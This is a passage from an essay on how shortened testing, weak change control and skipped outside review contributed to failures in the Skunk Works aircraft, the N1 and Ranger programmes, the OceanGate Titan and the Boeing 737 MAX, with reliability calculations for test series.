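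Rule 10 calls for a list of the military standards that the team will knowingly not meet, with a reason for each. The list works like a set of waivers granted all at once. It makes departures from the standards visible, so the customer can object while changes are still cheap, and anyone who investigates later has a record.

The list has two weaknesses. The customer's project office agrees to it but also wants the aircraft soon, whereas NASA sends a waiver to an official outside the project's management. The word "knowingly" also limits the rule to departures the team has noticed, so it offers no protection when the team wrongly thinks it has met a standard.

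Customers could also tighten control when a project went badly. By late 1961 the A-12 was behind schedule and far over its original price. Bissell called one delay "extremely shocking", and the CIA sent a senior aeronautical engineer to work at Lockheed and monitor the programme.

### What else made the projects fast

The A-12 is a useful test of the rules because Johnson insisted on them. Robarge quotes Johnson's log for August 1959, which records Bissell's agreement that Lockheed would do business exactly as it had on the U-2. Lockheed had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget, with a final bill of $18,977,597 for 20 aircraft, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The A-12 had the same manager, customer and method, but its first official flight came almost a year late. The price rose from $96.6 million for 12 aircraft to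 more than $161 million for 10, which doubled the cost per aircraft.

The technology explains most of the difference. The U-2 was essentially a glider with a jet engine that Pratt & Whitney was already making for other aircraft. The A-12 had to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, and its skin reached 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit. At first Lockheed had to reject 95 percent of the titanium it received. Its engines weren't ready, so the A-12 made its early flights with weaker ones. It didn't sustain its intended speed and altitude until February 1964, and the CIA declared it ready for operations in November 1965, nearly six years after signing the contract.

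Johnson also saved time through the designs themselves. He promised to fly the U-2 by August 1955, while the prototype of Bell Aircraft's rival, the X-16, was not due before the spring of 1956. Some Air Force officials preferred the X-16 because it had two engines, ordinary wheels and an armoured, pressurised pilot's compartment, and they considered it more airworthy. Johnson designed the U-2 for the loads of a transport aircraft instead of a combat aircraft, and attached the tail with three bolts to save weight. The CIA calls the result "a very fragile aircraft that required great skill and concentration from its pilots". His lead over Bell may have come partly from organisation and partly from leaving things out, but the dates alone don't show how much each contributed.

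The usual figures for speed also leave out earlier work. Lockheed offered the U-2 design to the Air Force in May 1954, six months before the president approved the project. Design work on the A-12 began almost two years before the contract. The F-117 built on the Have Blue demonstrators, which Brown called "a real head start".

### Speed and losses in the Skunk Works aircraft

The table below lists the best-known projects. The A-12 and the SR-71, its larger Air Force version, have separate rows. The figures for the older aircraft come mostly from official histories, and those for Have Blue and the F-117 from the magazine of the Air & Space Forces Association, a private group that supports the Air Force.

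| Aircraft | Time to first flight | Number built | Aircraft and crew lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XP-80 and P-80 | 198 days from the letter contract | 1 prototype; over 6,000 in the whole family, including trainers | Prototype survived; 36 P-80 crashes in March–September 1946 alone; at least 7 test pilots killed | Knaack; Air & Space; *Managing Lockheed’s Skunk Works* |
| U-2 | About 8 months from approval | 20 in the first order | At least 2 shot down, in 1960 and 1962; accidents not counted | CIA; Robarge |
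| A-12 | 26 months from the contract | 15 | 6 aircraft, 3 crew | Robarge |
| SR-71 | About 24 months from the order | 31 ordered | None shot down; accidents not counted | Robarge |
| Have Blue | Under 2 years from the 1976 funding decision | 2 | Both aircraft | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| F-117 | 31 months from go-ahead | 59 | 3 aircraft and 2 pilots by 1990 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| DarkStar | About 2 years from the 1994 specification | Prototypes only | 1 drone, in 1996 | Nicolai for the specification |

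The Have Blue entry is inferred from an Air & Space Forces Magazine report that the F-117's first flight slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. No F-117 had flown yet, so these were almost certainly the two Have Blue demonstrators. The count of three deaths for the A-12 excludes the pilots of two chase planes (aircraft that accompany test flights), who also died during the programme.

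Six of the 15 aircraft were lost, a high proportion, but assessing the safety record also requires knowing how much they flew. The flights in Robarge's inventory total 2,988, with about 5,081 hours in the air, or one crash for about every 500 flights or 850 hours. To judge whether Johnson's methods were to blame, one would need the same figure for conventional programmes of the same period, such as Convair's B-58, a supersonic bomber built for the Air Force. The comparison would be rough, since the B-58 flew at about two-thirds of the A-12's speed.

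The favourable evidence has the same problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote in 1990 that three accidents in nine years gave the F-117 one of the Air Force's best safety records. The magazine counted years instead of flying hours, and the fleet was small because Lockheed was still delivering the aircraft for most of that period. Whether three losses among a few dozen aircraft is a good record depends on how much they flew and how other new fighters did at the same age.

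Without such comparisons, the table doesn't show whether exempt teams lose more or fewer aircraft than ordinary teams. It also doesn't show how many of these aircraft a slower programme would have saved, since some crashes might have happened anyway, only later. Famous projects are also a biased sample, because teams that failed early left few aircraft to crash and few people to write their history. An investigation of a single accident can sometimes tell us more, because it may identify the exact check that would have caught the fault.

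## Tests, inspections and change controls that are shortened or skipped

A team in a hurry can skip tests, inspections and change control for months without noticing a difference, because workers get most parts right and most changes are harmless. But investigators of a few well-known failures determined fairly precisely what went wrong, so we can ask which check would have caught the fault.

### The N1 and the Saturn V

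The Soviet N1 and the American Saturn V were rockets of nearly the same height, designed to send people to the Moon. The Saturn V's first stage had five very large engines. Soviet engineers hadn't mastered engines of that size, according to Smithsonian Magazine, so they gave the N1's first stage 30 smaller ones, 24 in an outer ring and six inside it.

If each engine on a 30-engine rocket had a 99 percent chance of lasting the flight, and failures were independent, all 30 would last on about 74 percent of flights. For a rocket with five engines, the figure would be about 95 percent. The N1 could keep flying with a few engines off, and an automatic system called KORD monitored the engines and shut down faulty ones. But engines can also affect one another through shared pipes, heat and vibration, which this calculation leaves out. To test for those effects on the ground, engineers have to fire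 the complete stage on a test stand.

Soviet engineers never test-fired the N1's complete first stage. Amusing Planet's *N1* (2025) explains that no stand at the Baikonur launch site could hold a stage with so much thrust, and that the tight schedule discouraged anyone from building one. Using a stand elsewhere would also have been hard, since each N1 arrived at the launch site in pieces carried in 165 railway cars, according to RussianSpaceWeb. New Space Economy adds that the designers had saved weight with explosively operated valves, which couldn't reopen after closing. The engineers could test engines one at a time, but they couldn't fire all 30 engines of a finished rocket together and then launch it.

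The launches therefore had to serve as the tests. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* describes how all 30 engines of the first N1 shut down about 70 seconds after liftoff on 21 February 1969. The second N1 fell back onto its launch pad that July, and two more failed in June 1971 and November 1972. RussianSpaceWeb dates the end of the whole lunar programme to May 1974, when a fifth rocket was nearly complete. Engineers did take time to fix some faults. After finding cracks in a load-bearing ring of the first stage in 1967, they spent almost a year fixing them, but they left other structural problems for later rockets.

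NASA skipped stage-by-stage flight testing for the Saturn V. Engineers usually tested a new rocket by launching the first stage with dummy upper stages, then replacing the dummies one at a time with live stages on later flights. George Mueller, who ran NASA's manned space flight office, thought this would use up too many rockets and too much time. He ordered the first Saturn V to fly with all three stages live, and it flew successfully, with nobody aboard, on 9 November 1967.

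Mueller could rely on evidence from ground tests. Engineers had already fired the stages, including the first stage with all five engines running. Stephen Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* describes how Wernher von Braun's team set off small bombs in the exhaust of the Saturn engines to make sure that an engine could recover from unstable burning. While cutting flight tests, Mueller also made two NASA centres expand their ground testing, according to NASA's *ASK Bookshelf* (2013), a summary of Johnson's book. The N1's managers also used live upper stages on the first launch, but they had never test-fired a complete first stage.

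Ground tests didn't catch every problem with the Saturn V. On its second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook along its length while the first stage was burning, a vibration engineers call pogo. Two second-stage engines then shut down early, and the third stage failed to restart. Stephen Johnson writes that engineers could test for pogo only in flight, so a test stand at Baikonur might not have revealed it in the N1. Amusing Planet, however, lists pogo among the problems left to be found in flight because the N1 had no such test.

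One of the faults had not shown up in the ground firings, because frost had formed on a small, cold fuel line and damped its vibration. In flight the line vibrated too much and broke. But the engineers could compare the flight with a long record of ground firings, and they traced and fixed the faults. The third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December.

### How many clean flights are enough

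Neither rocket flew often enough for its flights alone to prove that it was reliable. A standard formula gives the number of trials without a failure that would be enough. Suppose that a machine works on a fraction *R* of its trials, and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is then *R*ⁿ, so a mediocre machine can get through a short series by luck. A tester who wants to be confident at level *C* that the reliability is at least *R* needs a series so long that a machine with a reliability of only *R* would get through it with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives:

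*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The machine needs 299 trials without a failure to show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. The tester calculates this by dividing ln(0.05), which is −2.996, by ln(0.99), which is −0.01005, and rounding the result, just over 298, up to the next whole number. A shorter series without a failure can show only a lower reliability at the same confidence.

| Trials, all successful | Reliability shown with 95 percent confidence |
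|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 22 percent |
| 5 | 55 percent |
| 29 | 90 percent |
| 59 | 95 percent |
| 299 | 99 percent |
| 2,995 | 99.9 percent |

These figures are lower limits, not estimates. A machine that has worked five times out of five may be excellent, but five successes are too few to rule out that it fails almost half the time. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total instead of 299 to show 99 percent reliability, and no others may fail.

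DarkStar, the reconnaissance drone with the one-page specification, first flew on 29 March 1996 and crashed just after takeoff on its second flight, on 22 April. The table shows why the first flight was weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. A modified, more stable version didn't fly until June 1998, so the crash delayed the project by about as long as it had taken to get from the specification to the first flight. The change to a more stable design suggests that the fault was in the aircraft's basic behaviour. If so, the project needed better analysis and ground testing, because extra flights would have revealed the fault only through a crash.

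It was not practical to fly DarkStar 299 times before deciding whether to continue, and a Moon rocket is far too expensive to fly that often. Two perfect flights would have shown a reliability of only 22 percent for the Saturn V, and its second flight was far from perfect. NASA put astronauts on the third because it had thousands of seconds of engine firing and a good explanation of each fault. Aircraft are cheaper to test by repeated flights. Test pilot Jon Beesley says in *Nighthawk Memories* (Rhodes, 2008), a collection of recollections of the F-117, that the test fleet flew 15 to 20 times a week. At that rate, 299 flights would take about 15 to 20 weeks.

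The formula also assumes that all the trials use the same design under the same conditions, and that later use will be similar. A prototype's early flights are usually easier than routine ones, as with the P-80. Hal Farley took off at dawn for the F-117's first flight because the air was smoother then, and he left the landing gear down throughout. Even so, the nose swung from side to side until he switched on a sensor that the team had planned to use only at a higher altitude. A hundred flights like that would provide little evidence of how the aircraft would perform for a squadron pilot carrying a bomb at night in bad weather, and even less of how an aircraft with different wiring would perform.

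### Building before the tests are finished

Concurrency means starting production before testing is finished, so that a long test programme delays a weapon less. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps mostly finished testing first, an approach known as "fly before you buy". Stephen Johnson describes how a company built a prototype called the X-model, which the Army tested before asking for changes. The company then built a Y-model for another round of tests, and released the production drawings only after the Army had approved the Y-model.

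In one branch, a colonel and five other officers managed six aircraft projects like this, so exempt teams aren't the only ones with small government offices. Six officers were enough because the work was slow and the contracts had fixed prices.

In the 1950s, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's long-range missile programme, had research, testing and manufacturing go on at the same time instead of one after another. Anyone who believed the Soviet Union might get such missiles first had a good reason to accept the extra risk. But the early missiles failed more than half the time, and by 1959 Congress was questioning the Air Force's methods. Engineers responded with more rigorous testing and analysis, which made the missiles more reliable but kept them expensive.

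The later testers find a fault in a concurrent programme, the more work it causes. If they find a bad bracket before production starts, a designer changes one drawing. If they find it after the factory has built 20 aircraft, somebody also has to find and alter all 20, and mechanics have to maintain aircraft in two different configurations until that is done. A concurrent programme therefore needs change control more than a slow one does, although its managers have less time for it.

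The F-117 was a concurrent programme. The Air Force asked Lockheed to turn the Have Blue demonstrators into a weapon "even though the design wasn't completely tested", as the Lockheed mathematician Denys Overholser recalled. Lockheed Martin dates the contract to November 1978 and the first flight to June 1981. The first production aircraft was ready to fly ten months later, in April 1982, and the F-117 became operational in October 1983. In 1985, Beesley lost a tail fin during a test with a bomb hanging out in the airstream. He landed safely and the engineers fixed the problem, but by then the Air Force had been relying on the aircraft for more than a year. Accepting this risk gave the Air Force an operational stealth aircraft five years after the contract.

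### The first production F-117

On 20 April 1982 Robert Riedenauer, a Lockheed test pilot, took off in that aircraft on its final acceptance test. Shea (2007), an Air Force historian, describes the crash in *Bandit 103, instrumental to F-117 development, passes*. At about 30 feet Riedenauer found that the aircraft was responding in pitch and yaw in the opposite direction to what he expected. It flipped over and hit the ground. Rescuers had to cut him out of the cockpit. Both his legs were badly broken, and he spent seven months in hospital.

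The investigators found crossed wires between two rate gyros, the sensors that measure how fast an aircraft is turning. One gyro measured pitch, the movement of the nose up and down, and the other measured yaw, its movement from side to side. The F-117's computers used these measurements to keep the aircraft steady. With the wires crossed, a small upward movement of the nose reached the computers as a sideways one. They moved the control surfaces to correct it, and so pushed the aircraft sideways for no reason while leaving the nose to rise. (A simple swap would send corrections to the wrong axis and not in the wrong direction, so "opposite" may be a loose description.)

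Tests of individual parts would not have found this fault, because nothing was wrong with the gyros or the computers. Lockheed also had good evidence about the design, because Farley and his colleagues had spent two years and hundreds of hours working on the flight controls in a simulator and had tried them in another aircraft that could imitate the F-117. But a simulator could not show how a technician had wired the sixth aircraft.

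Shea doesn't explain how the wires came to be crossed. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 138781* (2011) reports that a major design change had put the inputs to the flight-control computer in a different order than on earlier aircraft, and that this surprised Lockheed's workers. They may therefore have connected the wires in a way that had been correct on the previous five aircraft. This fits Lockheed's known habit of changing the F-117 from one aircraft to the next. But the entry is weak evidence, because a member of the public wrote it and cited Wikipedia.

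The accounts also disagree about simpler facts. They and *Aircraft Photo of 80-0785*, a picture caption that puts the crash at Tonopah in Nevada, give three different serial numbers for the aircraft between them. The Air Force didn't admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988, so no public inquiry could settle such details while memories were fresh.

Which account is right matters because each places the failure at a different step. If the drawings were correct and a technician misread them, inspection failed, because an inspector who compared the wiring with the drawings should have noticed the error. But if the design had just changed, an inspector who used an old drawing, or relied on his knowledge of the earlier aircraft, could have checked every wire carefully and still passed the aircraft. The fault would then have begun in change control, with whoever changed the order of the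 inputs without making sure that the people on the factory floor knew. None of the accounts describes what the inspectors did. Under Kelly Johnson's rules Lockheed ran its own inspections, so perhaps nobody from outside rechecked the wiring.

A simple check would have caught the fault in either case. Someone switches the system on, turns each sensor by hand, and watches which control surface moves and in which direction. This works even if the drawing is wrong, because it checks what the aircraft does. Better still, a designer can give the two connectors different shapes so that nobody can swap them. Lockheed had reason to think about this, because crossed wires had already brought down one of its A-12s.

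### Ranger's six failures

NASA's Ranger programme is a much better documented case of weak change control. The Ranger probes were meant to send back data before crashing into the Moon. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built them and launched five in 1961 and 1962. Burke (2013), the programme's first project manager, recalled that none of the five returned useful scientific data.

Faults in the launch rockets spoiled the first three Ranger flights. Rangers 1 and 2 never left low Earth orbit, and Ranger 3 missed the Moon. Ranger 4 launched successfully, but its central computer failed and it hit the Moon without sending back anything useful. *Lunar Impact*, the NASA history by Hall (1977), gives the suspected cause as a tiny metal flake that floated loose in zero gravity and touched two live pins. (Stephen Johnson gives much the same account of Ranger 3, probably by mistake.) JPL added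 fuses, a backup clock and other protection. Ranger 5 then lost power from its solar panels 73 minutes after launch on 18 October 1962, apparently because of another short circuit. Its battery ran down within hours, and it missed the Moon by 450 miles.

JPL's managers had heard a serious warning before that flight. NASA required them to bake the probes to kill germs that might contaminate the Moon. Rolph Hastrup, the engineer in charge of this, wrote in July and August 1962 that the heat was damaging electronic parts and that NASA should reconsider the whole policy. Clifford Cummings, who ran the lunar programme at JPL, wouldn't recommend such a big change until he had seen how Ranger 5 performed. JPL did ask for waivers for some parts in later probes, and NASA granted them. A requirement can make a machine less reliable, and the people who ask for a waiver are sometimes right.

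Two inquiries followed the loss of Ranger 5. In one, a committee of senior JPL staff from outside the project found that the probe depended on a long chain of parts, almost none of which had backups, and that section chiefs hardly reviewed their engineers' work. The quality of a probe depended heavily on "the inspiration, skill, and attention of individual cognizant engineers". Admirers of small teams often praise them for this reliance on individual engineers. The committee thought that Rangers 6 to 9 would do no better unless JPL changed its inspection, testing and management.

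NASA's own board, under Albert Kelley, was harsher. It described JPL's approach as "shoot and hope", because JPL was using flights to learn things it should have learned from ground tests. The board asked for new procedures for design review, change control, testing and quality assurance, and wanted JPL to stop baking the parts. It also wanted NASA to settle on clear objectives, since the probes were supposed to serve the Apollo programme, scientists and future planetary missions all at once. The board put the chance of a successful launch at no more than 50 percent and called for better inspection of the rockets.

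JPL's staff thought this was partly unfair. NASA had accepted Ranger as a high-risk project in 1960, the race with the Soviet Union had set the schedule, and large facilities for testing spacecraft on the ground hadn't existed.

JPL replaced Burke with Harris Schurmeier as Ranger project manager in December 1962, and NASA postponed Ranger 6. The probe's only objective was now to take close-up pictures of the Moon. NASA removed eight scientific experiments, which freed 50 pounds for backups such as a second battery, a second radio transponder and a duplicate set of steering jets. Engineers coated exposed terminals with plastic so that loose flakes couldn't cause a short circuit. JPL also tightened its control over design changes, set laboratory-wide testing standards and circulated detailed reports of every problem found in testing. In his book, Stephen Johnson adds progressive design freezes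 to the lessons of Ranger. Under these freezes, parts of the design are fixed one after another, and any later changes to them need approval.

More communication between projects soon proved useful. In September 1963 the team in charge of the launch rockets told JPL about loose flakes of gold in certain diodes, electrical parts the size of a grain of rice. The flakes had caused two serious test failures in a rocket's guidance equipment. Rangers 6 and 7 already contained hundreds of the same diodes, and all of them had passed JPL's tests, which couldn't reproduce weightlessness. JPL replaced those in critical places, and the launch moved to January 1964.

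Ranger 6 reached the Moon on schedule and crashed there on 2 February 1964, but its cameras sent no pictures. NASA attributes the failure to a short circuit three days earlier, as the rocket dropped its booster engines. *Part II. The New Ranger*, the second half of Hall's history, gives the likely sequence. A connector in the rocket's nose fairing had allowed ground crews to run the cameras before launch. One of its pins carried 20 volts from the camera battery, and another pin a quarter of an inch away needed only 3 volts to switch the cameras on. When the engines dropped away, about 400 pounds of liquid oxygen and kerosene spilled out and caught fire. The flash spread up the rocket, entered around the small door over the pins and connected them electrically. The engines separated 140.008 seconds after liftoff, and the television system came on 0.49 seconds later.

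JPL had waived the final design review of the television system to save time. The review might well have missed this fault, because the danger came from the rocket and the connector. RCA built the cameras, JPL built the probe and other companies built the rocket. Stephen Johnson calls this an interface failure, a fault at the boundary between two parts. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a mix-up over units at another such boundary. NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success* recommends connections so simple that one person can understand them completely and deal with every effect of a change on either side.

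The worst interfaces Stephen Johnson describes were in Europe, on the Europa rocket, which seven governments helped build. The office that was supposed to put the rocket together couldn't award contracts or direct the engineering. When German and Italian engineers first tried to connect their sections, the rings had different diameters. Every flight that combined stages from different countries failed. Johnson treats this as evidence that a large project needs someone with the authority to control changes, but several governments that didn't want to share their technology would probably have struggled under any system.

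### Whether the new controls saved Ranger

According to a report for the U.S. Congress, Rangers 7, 8 and 9 all succeeded and sent back thousands of pictures of the Moon. None of the five flights before the reforms succeeded, while three of the four after them did. On their own, these results seem to support the conclusion that the new controls saved the project. If the three successes had fallen at random among the nine flights, the chance of all three coming in the last four would have been 4 in 84, or about 5 percent.

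But launch rockets, which JPL didn't build or control, had spoiled the first three flights. Without those flights, the record is no successes in two flights before the reforms and three in four after them. By the same calculation, chance would produce that difference one time in five, so it is weak evidence that the probes had become more reliable.

JPL's Mariner 2, which used the basic Ranger design, flew past Venus in December 1962, before the reforms could have had any effect. This showed that the laboratory could succeed under the old system, even without backups. Nobody had baked Mariner's parts, which suggests that Hastrup was right about the heat. But the JPL committee thought Mariner's detailed engineering was also better, so the comparison doesn't show whether the heat or the engineering made the difference.

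NASA and JPL also changed too many things at once for anyone to measure the effect of change control alone. They removed experiments, added backups, stopped baking the parts and left 15 months between the launches of Rangers 5 and 6. NASA moved responsibility for the launch rockets to a different centre, where the staff working on them grew from 32 to 67 in six months. The backups may have helped most, since a single fault had been enough to disable each of the earlier probes.

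Better evidence that checking in general works comes from an unusually clean comparison of two launches in 1962. In July, JPL lost Mariner 1, which had cost nearly $14 million, because a guidance part in its rocket failed and somebody had left a hyphen out of the guidance equations. The same part failed during the launch of Ranger 5 three months later, but the equations included the hyphen and the rocket stayed on course.

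The reforms also produced a probe that worked on the first attempt, except for its cameras. Before the flight, JPL had run a test version through 13 simulated missions of 66 hours each, with one subsystem failure. Even 13 perfect runs would have shown a reliability of only about 79 percent, and the test chamber could not reproduce weightlessness or burning kerosene.

After Ranger 6 the controls became stricter still. JPL increased its engineers at the RCA factory from three to about 25, and every report of a camera problem needed a signature from one of them. A special NASA committee had to accept Ranger 7 before it left California and again before launch. Then, in March 1964, RCA's inspectors opened a sealed camera module and found a plastic bag containing 14 screws and a lock washer. The inspection records were missing for the twelve hours in which workers had sealed the module.

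Some people at RCA suspected sabotage. Schurmeier's deputy, Gordon Kautz, questioned the staff and concluded that people exhausted from working around the clock had made a mistake. Opening all the other modules would have taken at least a month and cost about $500,000, so he and Schurmeier agreed to leave them shut. The most closely watched Ranger therefore flew without a full inspection, and Kautz was still worried about it on launch day.

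The project also launched Ranger 7 without knowing what had disabled Ranger 6. Schurmeier had ended the official search in June without finding the cause. Alexander Bratenahl, a JPL physicist, kept working on the problem alone and identified the flash in mid-July, but he didn't realise how much the answer mattered to the project. He sent his memo to a colleague who was busy preparing for the photographs. It arrived shortly after the flight and was forgotten on the colleague's desk.

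Ranger 7's rocket had produced the same kind of flash when it dropped its engines on 28 July, but the cameras were unharmed. RCA had reworked the television system by then, which may have prevented another short circuit even though nobody on the project yet knew how the one on Ranger 6 had happened. Alternatively, Ranger 7 may have escaped damage by luck.

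## Approval by people outside the team

The two managers who decided not to open Ranger 7's sealed modules were responsible for both the schedule and the budget. They may well have been right, but someone with no launch date to meet might have weighed the same facts differently. That is a good reason to have an outsider approve even a competent team's work.

Outsiders also have to ask about assumptions that the team may no longer notice. Engineers who have worked on a design for three years tend to forget what they took for granted in the first month. An outsider whose approval is required can stop the work until somebody answers, whereas a reviewer who can only give advice depends on the manager to act on it.

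### Four degrees of independence

The least independent reviewer is a colleague on the same team, who knows the machine well and costs almost nothing, but has the same boss and deadline. A reviewer from another department, such as a company's quality office, has a different immediate boss, but both bosses answer to one chief executive, who can overrule or fire either of them.

A paid outside body has other customers and a reputation to protect. A long-established example in shipping is the classification society, a private organisation that sets standards for vessels, checks the plans, witnesses important tests and surveys the finished vessel. But the owner pays for the work and can often choose another society or none. A regulator is more independent, because the law requires the company to deal with it. But regulators often have too few specialists, and politicians can cut their numbers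 further, as happened to the Pentagon's test office in 2025.

Reviewers further from the team usually know less about the machine, so a careful project uses several kinds of reviewer at once. OceanGate, the Washington state company that built the Titan submersible, could have used all four kinds but overruled or avoided each one.

### The Titan's first hull

OceanGate wanted to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Submersibles for such depths usually have a spherical hull of steel or titanium. OceanGate's submersible, the Titan, instead had a carbon-fibre cylinder, five inches thick, with a titanium dome at each end. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate chose this design largely because its light weight made the vessel cheaper to move and launch, and because a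 cylinder has more usable room than a sphere of the same volume. The Canadian investigators know of no other carbon-fibre hull that has carried people on deep-ocean dives.

Early tests gave good reason to worry. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a contractor's 2015 analysis put the cylinder's implosion depth at about 13,200 metres. In June 2016, however, a one-third scale model imploded at about 4,200 metres.

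OceanGate had a full-size hull made anyway. In January 2018 its director of marine operations inspected the vessel and reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in offcuts from the cylinder. Delamination means that the material's layers have separated. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, discussed the report with him on 19 January and fired him four days later. The former director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the agency's slow response a missed opportunity, since an early investigation might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its plans.

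That year, OceanGate also abandoned its plan to have the Titan classed. Dozens of people in the submersible industry signed a letter urging Rush to have a classification society review and witness his tests. They never formally sent it, but the chairman of their committee told him what was in it.

During dives in the Bahamas in 2019, people aboard OceanGate's submersible heard cracking sounds, and that spring an employee found a crack in the hull. The director of engineering refused to sign off on that summer's expedition to the Titanic. OceanGate fired him soon afterwards, but it cancelled the expedition and eventually scrapped the hull. So an insider whose approval is required can sometimes stop a project, at least when the damage is visible. The U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage employees and contractors from raising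 safety concerns.

### The second hull and the loud bang

For the second hull, OceanGate tried a different kind of carbon fibre. Two scale models developed wrinkles and failed their tests in 2020. The American and Canadian reports give different depths for these failures, but all are much shallower than the Titanic's.

The company then switched to building the cylinder in five layers, curing each one separately and gluing it to the next. Electroimpact, the outside firm that made the cylinder, had insisted on this method because it thought the cylinder would be stronger, and had agreed to pay the extra cost. But OceanGate had decided to save money by not building a scale model this way, so the first thing anyone built with this method was the hull that carried customers.

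Another contractor had calculated the strength of the hull from theoretical values and recommended tests of the actual material. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found no sign that anyone did them. Its own laboratory later tested an offcut and got a safety factor of 1.11 around the circumference of the cylinder, below the 1.25 that OceanGate had adopted. A factor of 1.25 means that a structure can carry 25 percent more than its heaviest planned load.

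The hull passed four pressure tests and made 13 successful dives to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. By the formula used earlier for rockets, 13 successes in a row show a reliability of only about 79 percent. Even that figure holds only if the hull was as strong on the last dive as on the first.

On 15 July 2022, as the Titan came up from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. People on board attributed it to the hull shifting in its metal cradle. Rush looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more dives that month.

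OceanGate had fitted the hull with strain gauges, which measure how much a material deforms. It plotted their readings against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The National Transportation Safety Board plotted the same readings against depth and found a clear change after the bang. Before it, strain had risen in a straight line as the Titan went deeper. On the next three dives, some gauges gave a curved line near the surface. The investigators took this as a sign that layers of the hull had separated, and a piece of the wreckage showed that two layers had rubbed together before the implosion.

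Plotting load against deformation is a standard way to assess a material, so an outside engineer would probably have tried it, although the investigators had the advantage of already knowing that the hull had failed. OceanGate also had acoustic sensors that counted the sounds of tiny cracks and warned the pilot if there were too many. The company had set the warning levels using earlier hulls and models made by other methods, and the damage from dive 80 never triggered a warning.

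The Titan then spent part of the winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, where any water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. On earlier expeditions it had travelled on deck, but in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles through open ocean. On 18 June it imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board.

The two boards disagree somewhat about the cause. The American investigators put more weight on the bang and on later damage of unknown origin, while the Canadian investigators put more weight on damage that built up with every dive. Both found that OceanGate had never established how strong its hull was.

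Rush piloted that dive himself, so he had all the incentive he needed to make the vessel safe. He still didn't know how strong the hull was, and he had fired people who tried to warn him.

### Whether classification slowed innovation

Rush told one critic that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". In a 2019 blog post, the company argued that having to explain every new idea to an outside body got in the way of rapid innovation. It added that classification wasn't enough to make a dive safe, because surveyors came at most once a year and couldn't ensure that the crew followed procedures in between.

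OceanGate was partly right. No recognised standard existed for carbon-fibre submersible hulls. The US Coast Guard's guidance dated from 1993 and limited depth to what rescuers could reach, which for divers meant 45 metres. According to a former Coast Guard captain, this limit helped make certifying another of OceanGate's vessels unfeasible. A rule that forbids every trip to the Titanic does little to help someone make the trip safely. The company also had a point about annual surveys, because the Titan dived again four days after the bang.

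Classification societies could approve unusual materials, though the process was slow. The National Transportation Safety Board lists nine other crewed submersibles that could dive to the Titanic, all designed and operated under classification society review or to a military standard. One of them, the Limiting Factor, can go to 11,000 metres. None of the nine carried paying passengers, so their owners may have had less need to keep costs down. Still, they are good evidence that outside review is compatible with ambitious design.

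OceanGate didn't gain much time by avoiding review. It planned to reach the Titanic in 2019 but got there in July 2021, mainly because its first hull had cracked. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada considers it normal practice to put a new kind of hull through hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles with nobody on board. OceanGate's pressure tests took about eight to ten hours each, so 300 eight-hour cycles would have taken 100 days of continuous testing. This would have been expensive and might have destroyed the hull, but it would have taken far less time than the two-year delay. OceanGate's first director of engineering said Rush was under extreme pressure to find money, so cost probably mattered at least as much as the speed of innovation.

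The argument about annual surveys is a reason to add checks during an expedition, but not to drop the checks on the hull. A classification society would probably have refused this hull or demanded a different one, which would indeed have slowed OceanGate down.

Regulators never examined the Titan. US law requires inspection of any submersible that carries at least one paying passenger, but OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and did not register the vessel in any country. Canada's transport department knew the Titan was sailing from St John's, but not that it was unregistered. Jason Neubauer, who led the Coast Guard's investigation, called for stronger oversight that still leaves "a pathway for innovation", according to WorldPorts' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely "Preventable"* (2025).

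### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Unlike OceanGate, Boeing is one of the world's largest aircraft makers, and its 737 MAX airliner went through years of formal certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months. Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* reports 189 deaths in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, 346 in all.

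The FAA used delegated certification, in which a regulator lets the manufacturer's staff make approval findings on its behalf. It did so because an airliner contains far more detail than the agency's engineers could check, and Boeing's specialists knew that detail best. But Boeing employees who use the FAA's authority to approve Boeing's work are less independent than the regulator's own staff, because they are judging the work of their colleagues.

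Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added MCAS to make it handle like the older models. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It acted only if the aircraft had both a steep angle and a strong g-force, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the g-force condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A single faulty angle sensor could now activate MCAS soon after takeoff, and the software could start again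 after the pilots had corrected its effect. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, it listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

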